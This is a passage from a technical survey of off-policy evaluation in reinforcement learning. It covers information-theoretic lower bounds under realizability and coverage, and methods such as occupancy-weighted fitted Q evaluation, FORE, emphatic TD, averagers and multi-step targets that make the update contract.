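The same patterns appeared in 100 small neural networks, each with three hidden neurons, trained on a nine-state version of the chain. For some data distributions, the average error was worse than that of predicting zero, with or without a penalty. At one distribution, the error rose near $\eta = 0.001$ before it fell. Penalties made the results more consistent across random initialisations but also made the error larger.

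Theoretical guarantees that rely on a penalty can be too weak to rule out these failures. For one target-network method, Manek and Kolter calculated that the error bound on their example was thousands of times larger than the error from predicting zero. The best penalty also varies with the data distribution, and sometimes a penalty that works well for one distribution gives vacuous estimates for another. They recommend testing penalties across several orders of magnitude, but in off-policy evaluation there are no true values to compare the results with. A sudden change in the estimates as $\eta$ varies would be a warning. In the one-parameter example above, the estimates shrink smoothly to zero, so there is no such warning even though they have the wrong sign throughout.

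## Why a class that contains the true value function is not enough for any method

TD and FQE can fail on the two-state chain even though a table with one value per state recovers the right answer from the same data. Those failures come from the methods, so a better estimator might always succeed when the class contains the true value function and the data have good coverage. Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit for estimators based only on $\Sigma$, $C$ and $b$, but it doesn't rule out such an estimator, because a table uses more than those averages.

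Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that no such estimator exists. The conjecture is about the amount of data, since a table always works if every relevant state appears often enough. By the usual standard, the amount of data needed may grow polynomially with the horizon, the coverage coefficient, the inverse of the permitted error and the logarithm of the class size, but it must not grow with the number of states, which can be extremely large.

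They stated the conjecture for the problem of finding the best policy. They could not prove it, but they showed that two general styles of proof cannot work. They also proved that coverage and realizability are enough if the learner has a class of models of the whole process, one of which is correct. So if the conjecture is true, a small set of candidate value functions is much less useful than a small set of candidate models.

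### An error that doubles at every step

Wang, Foster and Kakade proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) that evaluation can require exponentially many samples even when a linear class contains the Q-function of every policy. Their example is an undiscounted process with $H$ steps. With eight features, each step has four ordinary states and one special state. From a special state, both actions lead to the next step's special state. From an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next step's special state, and action 2 leads to the state's counterpart at the next step.

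Each of the eight ordinary state-action pairs has its own feature. The special state's feature vector is half the sum of the vectors for the four ordinary pairs with action 1. These pairs all lead to the same place and have the same value, so any linear function that fits them gives the special state twice that value.

Ordinary states give no reward until the last step, where the reward is $+1$ or $-1$ with a mean of $r_0$. The special states' rewards make the true values follow the doubling pattern exactly. With 20 steps, the special state at the start has value $2^{20}r_0$ under every policy.

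The data contain the eight ordinary pairs equally often at each step, and never a special state. The feature covariance is then $I/8$, the most even spread possible for features of length 1. The starting state is worth 0 if $r_0 = 0$ and 1 if $r_0 = 2^{-20}$, but the data in these two cases differ only in whether a coin at the last step is fair or has a bias of about one in a million. Detecting that bias takes on the order of $4^{20}$ samples, about a trillion, although the process has only 100 states. With $d$ features, the number of samples needed grows like $(d/2)^H$.

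With a fixed horizon, FQE needs just one regression per step, working backwards from the last, so there is no repeated iteration that could diverge. Errors still grow, however. If the estimate for the next special state is $v$, all four ordinary pairs under action 1 get the target $v$, and the regression extrapolates to $2v$ at the current special state. The correct Bellman update there is $v$ plus the special state's reward, which equals $2v$ only if $v$ was already right. Each step therefore doubles the error. The estimate at the start is unbiased, but its variance is so large that, even with a million transitions per step, it is typically off by about 1,500, when the true value is 0 or 1.

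Errors grow on the two-state chain for a similar reason, but a different method solves that problem. Here, Wang and colleagues show that no estimator can avoid the exponential requirement. They also give a version with random transitions and rewards at only two states, so errors in estimated transitions can grow just as errors in estimated rewards do.

### No answer even with unlimited data

The same idea gives a much simpler and more extreme example with discounting. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) uses two states, A and B, with one action each. State A gives zero reward and leads to B. State B gives reward $r$ and leads back to itself. The single feature is $\gamma$ at A and 1 at B, and all the data come from A.

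The true values are

$$V(B) = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V(A) = \gamma\,V(B),$$

so the class contains them for every $r$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, they are 9 and 10 if $r = 1$, and both 0 if $r = 0$. But every transition in the data is the same in both cases: A, a reward of zero, then B. No estimator can distinguish the two, so an estimate of B's value must be off by at least 5 in one of them.

The feature covariance is $\gamma^2 = 0.81$, well away from zero, so the data would be good enough for ordinary regression, where one accurate label at A would fix $\theta$ and hence the value of B. But the Bellman equation provides only the constraint that A is worth 0.9 times as much as B, which every function in the class already satisfies. The matrix $A$ in the LSTD equation is therefore zero, and FQE's multiplier is exactly 1, so FQE returns whatever value it started with.

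In the finite-horizon construction, the last step supplies a label, because its rewards are in the data and nothing follows them. That label determines the starting value, but only after being amplified over many steps. Unlimited data would therefore solve the finite-horizon problem but not the discounted one. Amortila, Jiang and Xie leave open whether this reflects a fundamental difference between the two settings.

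In both examples, the data contains no samples from some states that the target policy visits, so the ratio of the policy's occupancy to the data distribution is infinite at those states. The examples show that well-spread features cannot make up for the missing data. Chen and Jiang's conjecture assumes that the ratio is bounded, a case neither example covers.

### Two candidate functions and a bounded ratio

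Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a counterexample with good coverage must have random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, the next state adds no noise to the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, so choosing the function with the smallest gap works. Random transitions add noise that is hard to distinguish from a real violation of the equation, because almost no state in a large state space appears twice in the data.

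Their process begins in a single state, where the target policy's action leads to a random member of a hidden "planted" subset of a much larger set of intermediate states. A planted state leads to X with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to Y. An unplanted state leads to Z with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to Y. X, Y and Z are absorbing, and the reward per step is 1 in X, 0 in Y and $\alpha/\beta$ in Z.

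With this reward in Z, planted and unplanted states have the same value, $\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, so the value function contains no information about which states are planted. The proof compares two families of processes, each of which includes every planted set of a given size. The values in the last row use $\gamma = 0.9$.

| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
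| Probability that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Overall shares of transitions to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Value of the target policy | 2.025 | 4.05 |

Half the data come from the intermediate states, sampled uniformly. The rest come from X, Y, the starting state and a further state reached by the other starting action. No data start in Z, so its reward never appears. The data can omit Z because no policy can reach an unplanted state, and therefore none can reach Z. The coverage ratio is at most 16 for every policy.

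To evaluate the target policy, we need $\alpha$, the probability that a planted state leads to X. We can't estimate it from the pooled transitions, because their shares are the same in both families. Seeing the same state more than once would help. For example, if the starting state leads to an intermediate state that also appears elsewhere in the data, that state is planted, and its next transition is evidence about $\alpha$. But such repeats are rare when there are many states. Foster and colleagues prove that with $S$ states and fewer than about $\sqrt[3]{S}/20$ transitions, no test can identify the family correctly more than three times in four. With $10^{18}$ states, 50,000 transitions are too few for reliable evaluation.

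The function class has only two members, one for each family. It contains the Q-function of every policy, because actions matter only in the starting state. The same example works for a linear class with two features, and for a horizon of three steps. So the difficulty doesn't come from a long horizon or a complicated class.

A complete class would have to be far larger. With $\gamma = 0.9$, applying the Bellman operator of a process in family 2 to the value function for family 1 gives 4.5 at planted states and 1.5 at unplanted ones, so each planted set produces a different function. A class that is complete for every process in the family must contain all of these functions. With 100 intermediate states, of which 25 are planted, there are about $2.4\times10^{23}$ possible sets. The logarithm of this number grows in proportion to the number of states, so the usual guarantee for FQE would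 also require data that grow with the number of states. A class of models would have the same problem, because it would need a model for each set.

The extra data make the problem hard. If the data included only reachable states, every intermediate state would be planted, and the share of transitions to X would estimate $\alpha$ directly. Foster and colleagues call the problem over-coverage. A bounded coverage ratio requires enough data on what the target policy visits, but does not limit the amount of irrelevant data.

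Data on unreachable states could be considered artificial, so a second construction uses only states that some policy reaches. It has several layers of intermediate states, and unplanted states in one layer lead to planted states in the next. Z is then reachable, but so rarely that its reward almost never appears in the data. The amount of data needed here grows either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon.

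### Merging states that the class can't tell apart

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that even the second construction uses data from only the first two steps of each run. They asked whether evaluation becomes feasible with more natural data, such as complete trajectories from one behaviour policy, and found that it doesn't if the class is only known to contain the target policy's Q-function.

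Their explanation starts with states that share the same values under each function in the class. If each such state appears at most once in the data, the learner cannot tell which of them behave alike. In the worst case, it can do no better than merge them into one state, whose transitions are an average of theirs weighted by the data. The learner then depends on how well the data cover this merged process, and that coverage can be much worse than coverage of the real one.

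In their example, each step has three states. The target policy moves from state 1 to state 2, then to state 3, where it stays, so it is always in state 3 from the third step on. The behaviour policy usually takes another action, which moves to state 3 with probability one half and otherwise stays in the same-numbered state. The share of data in states 1 and 2 therefore roughly halves at each step, but state 3 always has plenty of data. The real coverage ratio grows only like $H^3$.

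Now suppose the class can't distinguish states 1 and 2. Most of the data in the merged group come from state 1, where the target policy's action leads to state 2, which is also in the group. In the merged process, the target policy therefore seems to stay in the group for a long time. With $H = 20$, it appears to have at least a 3% chance of being there at the last step, while the behaviour policy is there about once in a million runs. The merged coverage ratio grows exponentially with $H$, although the target policy actually leaves the group after two steps.

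To turn this into a lower bound, Jia and colleagues replace each numbered state with a large set of observed states, so that the learner can't work out the numbers from repeated visits. They prove that, even though the class again has only two functions, the required number of transitions grows at least in proportion to the merged coverage coefficient $\bar C$. They also give a method that needs on the order of $\bar C H^6\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/\varepsilon^4$ transitions for a permitted error $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$. The worst-case requirement therefore grows in proportion to $\bar C$, though the two bounds still differ in their powers of $H$ and $\varepsilon$. Merging can also help, because if the class can't distinguish any states within a step, the merged ratio is 1, however poor the real coverage is.

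Complete trajectories would reveal the answer in this construction, because pairs of states two steps apart contain information that separate transitions lack. Jia and colleagues remove that information by inserting many copies of each step. In each copy, action 1 leaves the state unchanged and action 2 replaces it with a fresh draw from that step's data distribution. The behaviour policy chooses each action half the time, so the chance that it never redraws the state in 20 copies is about one in a million. If it redraws the state at least once, the state at the end of the copies is unrelated to the earlier part of the trajectory.

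The target policy always takes action 1, so the copies don't affect its value, and the coverage ratio at most doubles. A trajectory in the longer process is almost equivalent to a set of separate transitions in the original one, so the number of trajectories required still grows exponentially with $H$.

### When complete trajectories are enough

A stronger assumption about the class changes the answer. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, showed this for finding a near-optimal policy. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2026), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, extended it to evaluation. They make these assumptions:

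- The process lasts a fixed number of steps $H$, with rewards between 0 and 1.
- The Q-function of every policy that depends only on the current state is linear in $d$ known features.
- The data are complete, independent trajectories from one behaviour policy.
- At every step, no policy visits any state-action pair more than $C_0$ times as often as the behaviour policy does.
- The behaviour policy's action probabilities are known.

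Estimating the value to within $\varepsilon$ with high probability then requires about $C_0^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is polynomial but far from practical. If $C_0$, $H$ and $d$ are all 10, values range from 0 to 10, and the permitted error is 1, the formula gives $10^{15}$ trajectories.

The proof turns a realizable class into a complete one by changing the process slightly. It uses the argument that connects completeness for all policies to linear transitions, but applies it to the policies' Q-functions. If two policies differ only in the action they take in state $x$ at the next step, and those actions have different values, the probability of moving to $x$ must be linear in the features.

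The argument fails if all actions in $x$ have the same value, and such states can break completeness. For example, suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and another gives 0.5 now and 0.5 later. Both have value 1, so they can share a feature, but a complete class would also have to represent their different immediate rewards.

The solution is to skip states where the choice of action matters little. If no policy's Q-function differs by more than a threshold $\alpha$ between actions in a state, the method treats all actions there as the same. The modified process has linear rewards and transitions, so the linear class is complete for it if the class allows large enough parameters. The modification changes the policy's value by at most $H\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this error but requires larger parameters.

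When the method skips the next state, the regression target adds up the recorded rewards until the trajectory reaches a state that isn't skipped, then uses the current value estimate there. These targets require trajectories because separate transitions don't show which rewards and states came next.

The learner doesn't know which states to skip, because the right choice depends on the Q-functions of all policies. But a skipping rule needs only about $Hd^2$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the method can consider all such rules. It rejects those whose regressions leave the estimates on the data too uncertain. Each remaining rule gives an accurate estimate for a modified policy that follows the behaviour policy in skipped states and the target policy elsewhere.

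The method then has to find a modified policy whose value is close to the target policy's. It chooses the rule for which switching between the two policies' actions changes the estimated values least, averaged over the data at each step. Good coverage ensures that a small difference on the data means a small difference in value. The comparison uses the behaviour policy's action probabilities, so these must be known. Tkachuk and colleagues don't know of a computationally efficient way to do this search.

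None of this contradicts the lower bounds, because each of them lacks at least one of the assumptions.

| Result | Q-functions in the class | Coverage | Data | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Every policy's, linear | Features only | Transitions | Exponential in the horizon |
| Amortila, Jiang and Xie | Every policy's, linear | Features only | Transitions | No amount is enough |
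| Foster and colleagues, first construction | Every policy's, linear | Bounded ratio | Transitions, some from unreachable states | Grows with the number of states |
| Jia and colleagues | Only the target policy's | Ratio of order $H^3$ | Trajectories | Exponential in the horizon |
| Tkachuk and colleagues | Every policy's, linear | Bounded ratio | Trajectories, known behaviour policy | Polynomial |

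In Foster and colleagues' first construction, trajectories would make the problem easy because they would never enter an unplanted state, and a modest number of runs starting with the target policy's action would be enough to estimate its value. In Jia and colleagues' construction, trajectories are available, but the class gives no information about other policies, so the skipping argument cannot be applied.

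Chen and Jiang were therefore right that realizability and coverage are not enough for any method in the worst case. But the additional assumption doesn't have to be Bellman completeness. Tkachuk and colleagues don't require their original class to be complete, and instead assume a stronger form of realizability and trajectories from a known behaviour policy.

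## Making the update contract by changing weights, features or horizon

FQE can diverge because the Bellman operator and the regression shrink errors in different norms. We can prevent this by reweighting the data, by using a class whose fits are averages of their targets, or by observing more rewards before bootstrapping. None of these methods needs Bellman completeness, but each needs something beyond realizability and coverage, because those two alone are not enough for any method.

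### Weighting the regressions by occupancy

In *Fitted Q Evaluation Without Bellman Completeness via Stationary Weighting*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) proposed multiplying each squared error in the regression by the state-action pair's long-run probability under the target policy, divided by its share of the data. The weighted data then behave like on-policy data. A later revision of the paper replaces the long-run distribution with a discounted occupancy, which exists for every process.

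To define this occupancy, start from a state in the data and let the target policy choose every action, including the first. After each step, stop with probability $1-\beta$. The distribution of the pair at which the process stops is the occupancy $d_\beta$. Write $\xi$ for the distribution of the starting pair and $d_\beta^+$ for the distribution one step after $d_\beta$. A pair drawn from $d_\beta$ is either a starting pair, with probability $1-\beta$, or the successor of another pair drawn from $d_\beta$, so

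$$d_\beta = (1-\beta)\,\xi + \beta\, d_\beta^+ \;\ge\; \beta\, d_\beta^+.$$

One step under the target policy therefore raises no pair's probability by more than a factor of $1/\beta$. For two functions $f$ and $g$ with difference $h = f-g$, Jensen's inequality and this bound give

$$\|Tf-Tg\|_{d_\beta}^2 \;\le\; \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\beta^+}[h^2] \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\beta}[h^2] = \left(\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt\beta}\right)^2\|f-g\|_{d_\beta}^2.$$

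Regression with the weights $w = d_\beta/\mu$ is a projection in the same norm, so if the class is closed and convex, it cannot increase the distance between two functions. Each weighted round of FQE is then a contraction with factor $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$ whenever $\beta > \gamma^2$, which means $\beta > 0.81$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta > 0.9801$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The occupancy discount $\beta$ need not equal $\gamma$.

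On the two-state chain with equal shares of data, the starting distribution puts half its weight on state 1, and the target policy never returns there, so the weighted share of state 1 is $0.5(1-\beta)$.

| Occupancy discount $\beta$ | Weighted share of state 1 | Guaranteed factor | FQE multiplier on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.5 | None | 1.08 |
| 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.994 | 0.922 |
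| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.949 | 0.912 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.905 | 0.901 |

The guarantee is conservative, since FQE converges on this chain for any $\beta$ above one third. A larger $\beta$ speeds up convergence but moves the weights towards the long-run distribution, which may give almost no probability to the states where the policy starts. A larger $\beta$ can also concentrate the weight on a few transitions, which increases the variance of the estimates.

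Weighting also limits how far the fixed point can lie from the true value function. By the triangle inequality, its error in the $d_\beta$-norm is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma/\sqrt\beta}$$

times the smallest error in the class. For linear classes, Pythagoras's theorem improves this factor to $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2/\beta}$. With $\gamma=\beta=0.9$ the two factors are 19.5 and 3.2.

In the chain with rewards of −0.7 and 0.2, the true values are 1.1 and 2, but unweighted FQE converged to 9.25 and 18.5 with 33% of the data at state 1. Weighting with $\beta = 0.9$ reduces the share of state 1 to 3.3% and moves the fixed point to 1.01 and 2.02, close to the true values.

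### What happens when the weights are wrong

In practice the weights $\hat w$ are estimates. Their errors can change a regression only if the class fails to fit the targets. To see this for a linear class, let $g$ be the fit to $Tf$ with the correct weights and $\hat g$ the fit with the estimated ones. Call the part of the target that the correct fit misses $e = Tf - g$, the Bellman projection residual. The two regressions satisfy

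$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,e\,h] = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu[\hat w\,(Tf-\hat g)\,h] = 0$$

for every $h$ in the class. Choosing $h = g - \hat g$ and subtracting the first equation from the second gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\hat w\,(g-\hat g)^2\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(\hat w - w)\;e\;(g-\hat g)\big].$$

The weight error $\hat w - w$ appears only multiplied by $e$. Under Bellman completeness $e$ is zero, so the two fits agree wherever $\hat w$ is positive, however wrong the weights are. If the class is realizable but not complete, $e$ shrinks to zero as $f$ approaches $Q^\pi$. Weight errors then do not move the fixed point away from $Q^\pi$, but they can slow or prevent convergence.

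The general guarantee tolerates only small weight errors. If every weight is within a proportion $\varepsilon$ of the correct one, the contraction factor is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt\beta}\sqrt{\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

With $\beta = \gamma$, this is below 1 only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 5% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.5% at $\gamma = 0.99$. On actual problems, FQE can converge with much larger errors in the weights. On the chain with equal shares and $\beta = 0.9$, the weight on state 1 relative to state 2 could be up to 9.5 times too large before FQE stopped converging.

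With exact weights, we could find the policy's overall value without a Q-function by averaging the rewards under the occupancy and dividing by $1-\gamma$. But this method is much more sensitive to weight errors than weighted FQE. Suppose the target policy starts in state 1 of the chain with rewards −0.7 and 0.2, so its value is 1.1 and its occupancy of state 1 is 0.1. If we estimate that occupancy as 0.15, averaging the rewards gives 0.65 instead of 1.1. Weighted FQE gives 1.07 with the wrong weights and 1.04 with the right ones.

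FQE gives the same exact policy value as reward averaging if $\beta = \gamma$, the weights are exact, the occupancy begins at the policy's real starting states, and the class includes a freely adjustable constant. The average Bellman error at the fixed point is then zero, because otherwise changing the constant would improve the fit. The estimated policy value is therefore correct even if the class cannot represent $Q^\pi$. A class that contains only constants gives 1.1 here, but it gives −2.5 without weights and with equal shares of data.

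A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It takes the value implied by an estimated Q-function $Q$ and adds the weighted average of $TQ - Q$, divided by $1-\gamma$. With unlimited data, its error is the average of $(\hat w - w)(TQ-Q)$, divided by $1-\gamma$, which is zero if either the weights or the Q-function is correct.

### Tests with exact weights

Van der Laan and Kallus first tested weighted FQE with exact ratios, which separates the effect of the norm from errors in the weights. One test used a version of Baird's example with $\gamma = 0.95$, where the behaviour policy took the target policy's action with a probability between 0.7 and 1. As that probability fell, ordinary FQE reduced its error much more slowly, while weighted FQE kept nearly the same rate.

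This test favours the method. The target policy stays in a single state forever, so the stationary weights are zero for all transitions from the other states. The method also used a ridge penalty, which pulls the parameters towards zero, the correct answer here.

The second test used randomly generated Garnet MDPs with 100 states, four actions and five possible next states for each action. The five-feature class contained the true value function but was not complete. Each method ran for 200 rounds, and results were averaged over 200 random seeds. Ordinary FQE was stable at low discount factors but diverged exponentially once $\gamma$ exceeded about 0.92. Weighted FQE remained stable up to 0.99, the highest value tested. At the lower discount factors, where both methods converged, weighted FQE sometimes had a slightly larger error because it relied heavily on rare state-action pairs.

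### Estimating the weights by fitted iteration

The weights depend on the target policy's occupancy, which is unknown. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, estimate them with a method called FORE. It resembles FQE but moves probability forwards through the process instead of moving values backwards.

FORE begins by giving every transition a weight of 1. Each round moves the weighted data one step forwards under the target policy, then mixes the result with the starting distribution in proportions $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$. The new weights are the ratio of this mixture to the data distribution. The true occupancy ratio is the only set of weights that this update leaves unchanged. On the two-state chain starting in state 1, the first round gives the correct occupancies, 0.1 and 0.9, because both states lead to state 2.

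In a large problem, FORE fits the logarithm of the ratio with a function $h$. If $\omega$ denotes the current weights, $x$ a pair in the data and $x'$ the next pair, it minimises

$$\log \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[e^{h(x)}\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[h(x)] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\omega(x)\,h(x')\big]$$

and sets the new weights to $e^{h}/\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^{h}]$. The last two terms reward a high $h$ at starting pairs and at the successors of heavily weighted pairs. The first term penalises a high $h$ on the data as a whole. Apart from a constant, this loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the exact updated distribution to the fitted one, a standard measure of how different two distributions are.

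FORE avoids the norm mismatch because both of its steps can be analyzed in KL divergence. Moving two distributions through the same transitions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, and mixing both with the same starting distribution multiplies it by at most $\gamma$. If the log-ratio class is convex and contains the true log-ratio, the fitted distribution is at least as close to the true occupancy as the exact update was. So with unlimited data, each round multiplies the divergence from the true occupancy by at most $\gamma$, whatever the data distribution.

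FORE thus replaces completeness of the value class with realizability of the occupancy ratio. The intermediate ratios may lie outside the class. If the true ratio does too, the remaining KL error is at most proportional to the class's approximation error divided by $1-\gamma$. The theory also requires the following:

- The data cover the starting pairs and the successors of every pair in the data, including pairs that the target policy itself would not visit.
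- The log-ratios in the class are bounded. The constant in the finite-sample bound can grow as a power of the largest ratio that the class allows.
- The true ratio is positive everywhere in the data, and it is close to zero only on a small part of them.

The last requirement rules out the simple case where the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target policy always takes the first. The ratio is then zero for the second action, so its logarithm is undefined. Since the target policy is known, we can discard the data on actions it never takes. Discarding states it never visits is harder, because identifying them requires knowing the dynamics.

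Realizability of the ratio can also be a demanding assumption. In Foster and colleagues' first construction, where realizability and coverage were not enough for any method, the occupancy ratio is positive at planted states and zero at unplanted ones. A class containing the right ratio for every possible planted set would be enormous, as would a complete value class. Van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge that estimating the ratio may be at least as hard as estimating the value function when overlap is weak, the state space is high-dimensional or the target policy is nearly deterministic.

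The FORE weights brought the FQE multiplier below 1 in two test problems with realizable but incomplete value classes. The first was a seven-state process similar to Baird's, where one state had 5% of the data but 79% of the target policy's occupancy. Its multiplier was 2.103 with unlimited data, and the weights reduced it to 0.801. The second was a process with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, where the weights reduced the multiplier from 1.22 to 0.68.

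On 10,000 transitions from the Gaussian process, the typical error was about 42,000 for ordinary FQE and 0.052 for weighted FQE. Averaging rewards with the FORE weights gave an error of 0.428. A minimax method for learning the Q-function, which uses a second function class to detect Bellman errors, had the lowest error, 0.025. The ratio class in this test included the exact log-ratio as a feature, an advantage that real applications lack.

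Van der Laan and Kallus ran a less artificial test on CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Their version never ends and includes random noise, with $\gamma=\beta=0.98$. Rewards range from 0 to 3, so the policy's value cannot exceed 150. The two policies preferred the same action in every state, but the target policy chose more randomly. On 50 data sets of 25,000 transitions each, FORE weights reduced the mean absolute error in the target policy's value from 6.000 to 5.148, and the weighted estimate was better on 44 of them. This 14% improvement reflects a more accurate fixed point. The experiment did not test convergence, because both estimates came from solving for the fixed point directly.

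When coverage fails, a variant of FORE estimates the occupancy only up to the first pair that the data do not cover. With nonnegative rewards, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value. If the target policy starts in state 1 of the chain and the data include only that state, the covered occupancy is 0.1. If rewards also lie between 0 and 1, the policy's value is at least the reward in state 1 and at most that reward plus 9. This variant needs a classifier to identify the covered region in every round, and the classifier class must contain the right region for every set of weights that FORE might consider. Van der Laan and Kallus compare this condition to completeness.

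### Emphatic TD

Emphatic TD applies a similar correction while it processes the data in order, without first estimating a ratio. Let $\rho_t = \pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$ be the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities at step $t$. The simplest version maintains a number $F_t$, called the follow-on trace, which starts at 1 and multiplies each TD step:

$$F_t = 1 + \gamma\,\rho_{t-1}F_{t-1}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,F_t\,\rho_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma\phi_{t+1}^\top\theta - \phi_t^\top\theta\big)\,\phi_t.$$

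Here $\phi_t$ contains the features of the state at step $t$, since this version estimates state values. The trace grows when the target policy favours the recent actions. That policy would then often reach the current state from earlier states, so the value estimates of those earlier states depend on the current state's estimate.

On average, the trace weights each state in proportion to its discounted occupancy with $\beta = \gamma$, starting from the data distribution. For the chain with equal shares, the total average emphasis is 0.5 on state 1 and 9.5 on state 2, which gives the same 5% and 95% as occupancy weighting. The contraction inequality also shows why the average update is stable. If $f$ is a nonzero linear function and $f'$ its value at the next state,

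$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\gamma}[f^2] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\gamma}[f f'] \;\ge\; (1-\sqrt\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\gamma}[f^2] \;>\; 0,$$

so every eigenvalue of the reweighted matrix $A$ has a positive real part. Yu (2015), in *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that the value estimates of the actual, noisy algorithm converge with probability one on a single infinitely long trajectory. The theorem covers general off-policy data and linear features.

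The cost is variance, because the trace contains products of probability ratios. On the chain with equal shares, $\rho_t$ is 2 after a move to the right and 0 after a move to the left. The trace averages 10, but its mean square obeys

$$\mathbb{E}[F_t^2] = 1 + 1.8\,\mathbb{E}[F_{t-1}] + 1.62\,\mathbb{E}[F_{t-1}^2],$$

and therefore grows without limit. Half the time the trace is 1. About once in a thousand steps it is above 800, and about once in a million steps it is above 280,000.

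In 50 simulated trajectories on this problem, Sutton and colleagues found that ordinary off-policy TD diverged every time, while emphatic TD approached the correct value with occasional large deviations. Emphatic TD can thus converge with probability one even when its trace has infinite variance, but a practical run may need very small steps.

*A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton, 2017) compared emphatic TD with ordinary TD on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Emphatic TD ended with a lower error on both on-policy and off-policy data, although ordinary TD temporarily reached an even lower error before getting worse. Emphatic TD was significantly slower on off-policy data.

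When the function class is limited, users can choose where accuracy matters most by replacing the 1 in the trace formula with a larger or smaller number for each state. *Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (Mahmood, Yu and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this. Unlike weighted FQE, emphatic TD needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities and the original order of the data.

### Classes that average their targets

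In *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (1995), Geoffrey Gordon proposed restricting the function class instead. He studied averagers, methods whose fitted value at each point is a weighted average of the targets, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round. Nearest-neighbour averaging, interpolation on a fixed grid and state aggregation all qualify. State aggregation divides the state-action pairs into groups and gives each group one value.

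If two sets of targets differ by at most some amount, their averages differ by at most that amount too. An averager therefore never increases the sup-norm distance. Since the Bellman operator shrinks this distance by a factor of $\gamma$, each round of FQE with an averager does too. The data distribution affects the averages but cannot cause divergence.

For state aggregation, realizability is enough to make the fixed point correct with unlimited data, provided every group has some data. If the true values within each group differ by at most $\delta$, averaging changes $Q^\pi$ by at most $\delta$, so the fixed point $f$ satisfies

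$$\|f-Q^\pi\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|f-Q^\pi\|_\infty + \delta, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \|f-Q^\pi\|_\infty \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

FQE can converge to inaccurate values when states are grouped poorly. Suppose we merge both states of the chain with rewards −0.7 and 0.2, and 33% of the data come from state 1. Each round of FQE shrinks the distance to the fixed point by 10%, but the fixed point is −0.97 and the true values are 1.1 and 2.

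The coverage requirement changes too. The fixed point is the exact value function of a merged process, of the kind Jia and colleagues analysed. Errors from limited data accumulate along the target policy's path through this merged process, so the data must cover that path. This can be much harder than covering the policy's path through the real process.

Finer groups reduce the approximation error but need more data. Dividing each of CartPole's four state variables into 20 intervals gives 160,000 cells for each action, so 25,000 transitions would leave most of them empty. The linear class in the CartPole test had only 64 features and could generalise across the whole state space, but it was not guaranteed to be stable, as an averager is.

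### Longer targets

The remaining option is to leave the features and data weights alone and use $n$ observed rewards before bootstrapping. The current estimate then enters the target with a factor of $\gamma^n$ instead of $\gamma$. For linear features, write $\|\Pi\|_\infty$ for the largest factor by which the regression can increase the sup norm. As Lim and Lee show, $n$ is large enough for the update to contract in this norm once

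$$\gamma^n\,\|\Pi\|_\infty < 1.$$

The sup-norm error of the fixed point is then at most $1/(1-\gamma^n\|\Pi\|_\infty)$ times that of the least-squares fit to the true values. On the two-state chain with equal shares, where $\|\Pi\|_\infty = 1.2$, this factor is 35.7 for $n = 2$, 3.4 for $n = 5$ and 1.7 for $n = 10$. The factor approaches 1 as the targets approach complete returns.

Longer targets can also give a unique solution when the one-step equation doesn't have one. With one third of the data at state 1, the one-step multiplier on the chain is exactly 1, so no method based on $\Sigma$, $C$ and $b$ alone can find the answer. The two-step multiplier is 0.9, so the solution is unique. The two-step method succeeds because it also uses the second reward and the features two steps ahead.

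Off-policy data make these targets harder to obtain because the intermediate actions must follow the target policy. Importance sampling can correct for this, but it brings back the exponentially growing weights that Jiang and Xie describe, over $n$ steps instead of the whole trajectory. The table shows the trade-off on the chain with rewards −0.7 and 0.2 and 33% of the data at state 1. A target is usable only if the behaviour policy moved right at all $n$ steps.

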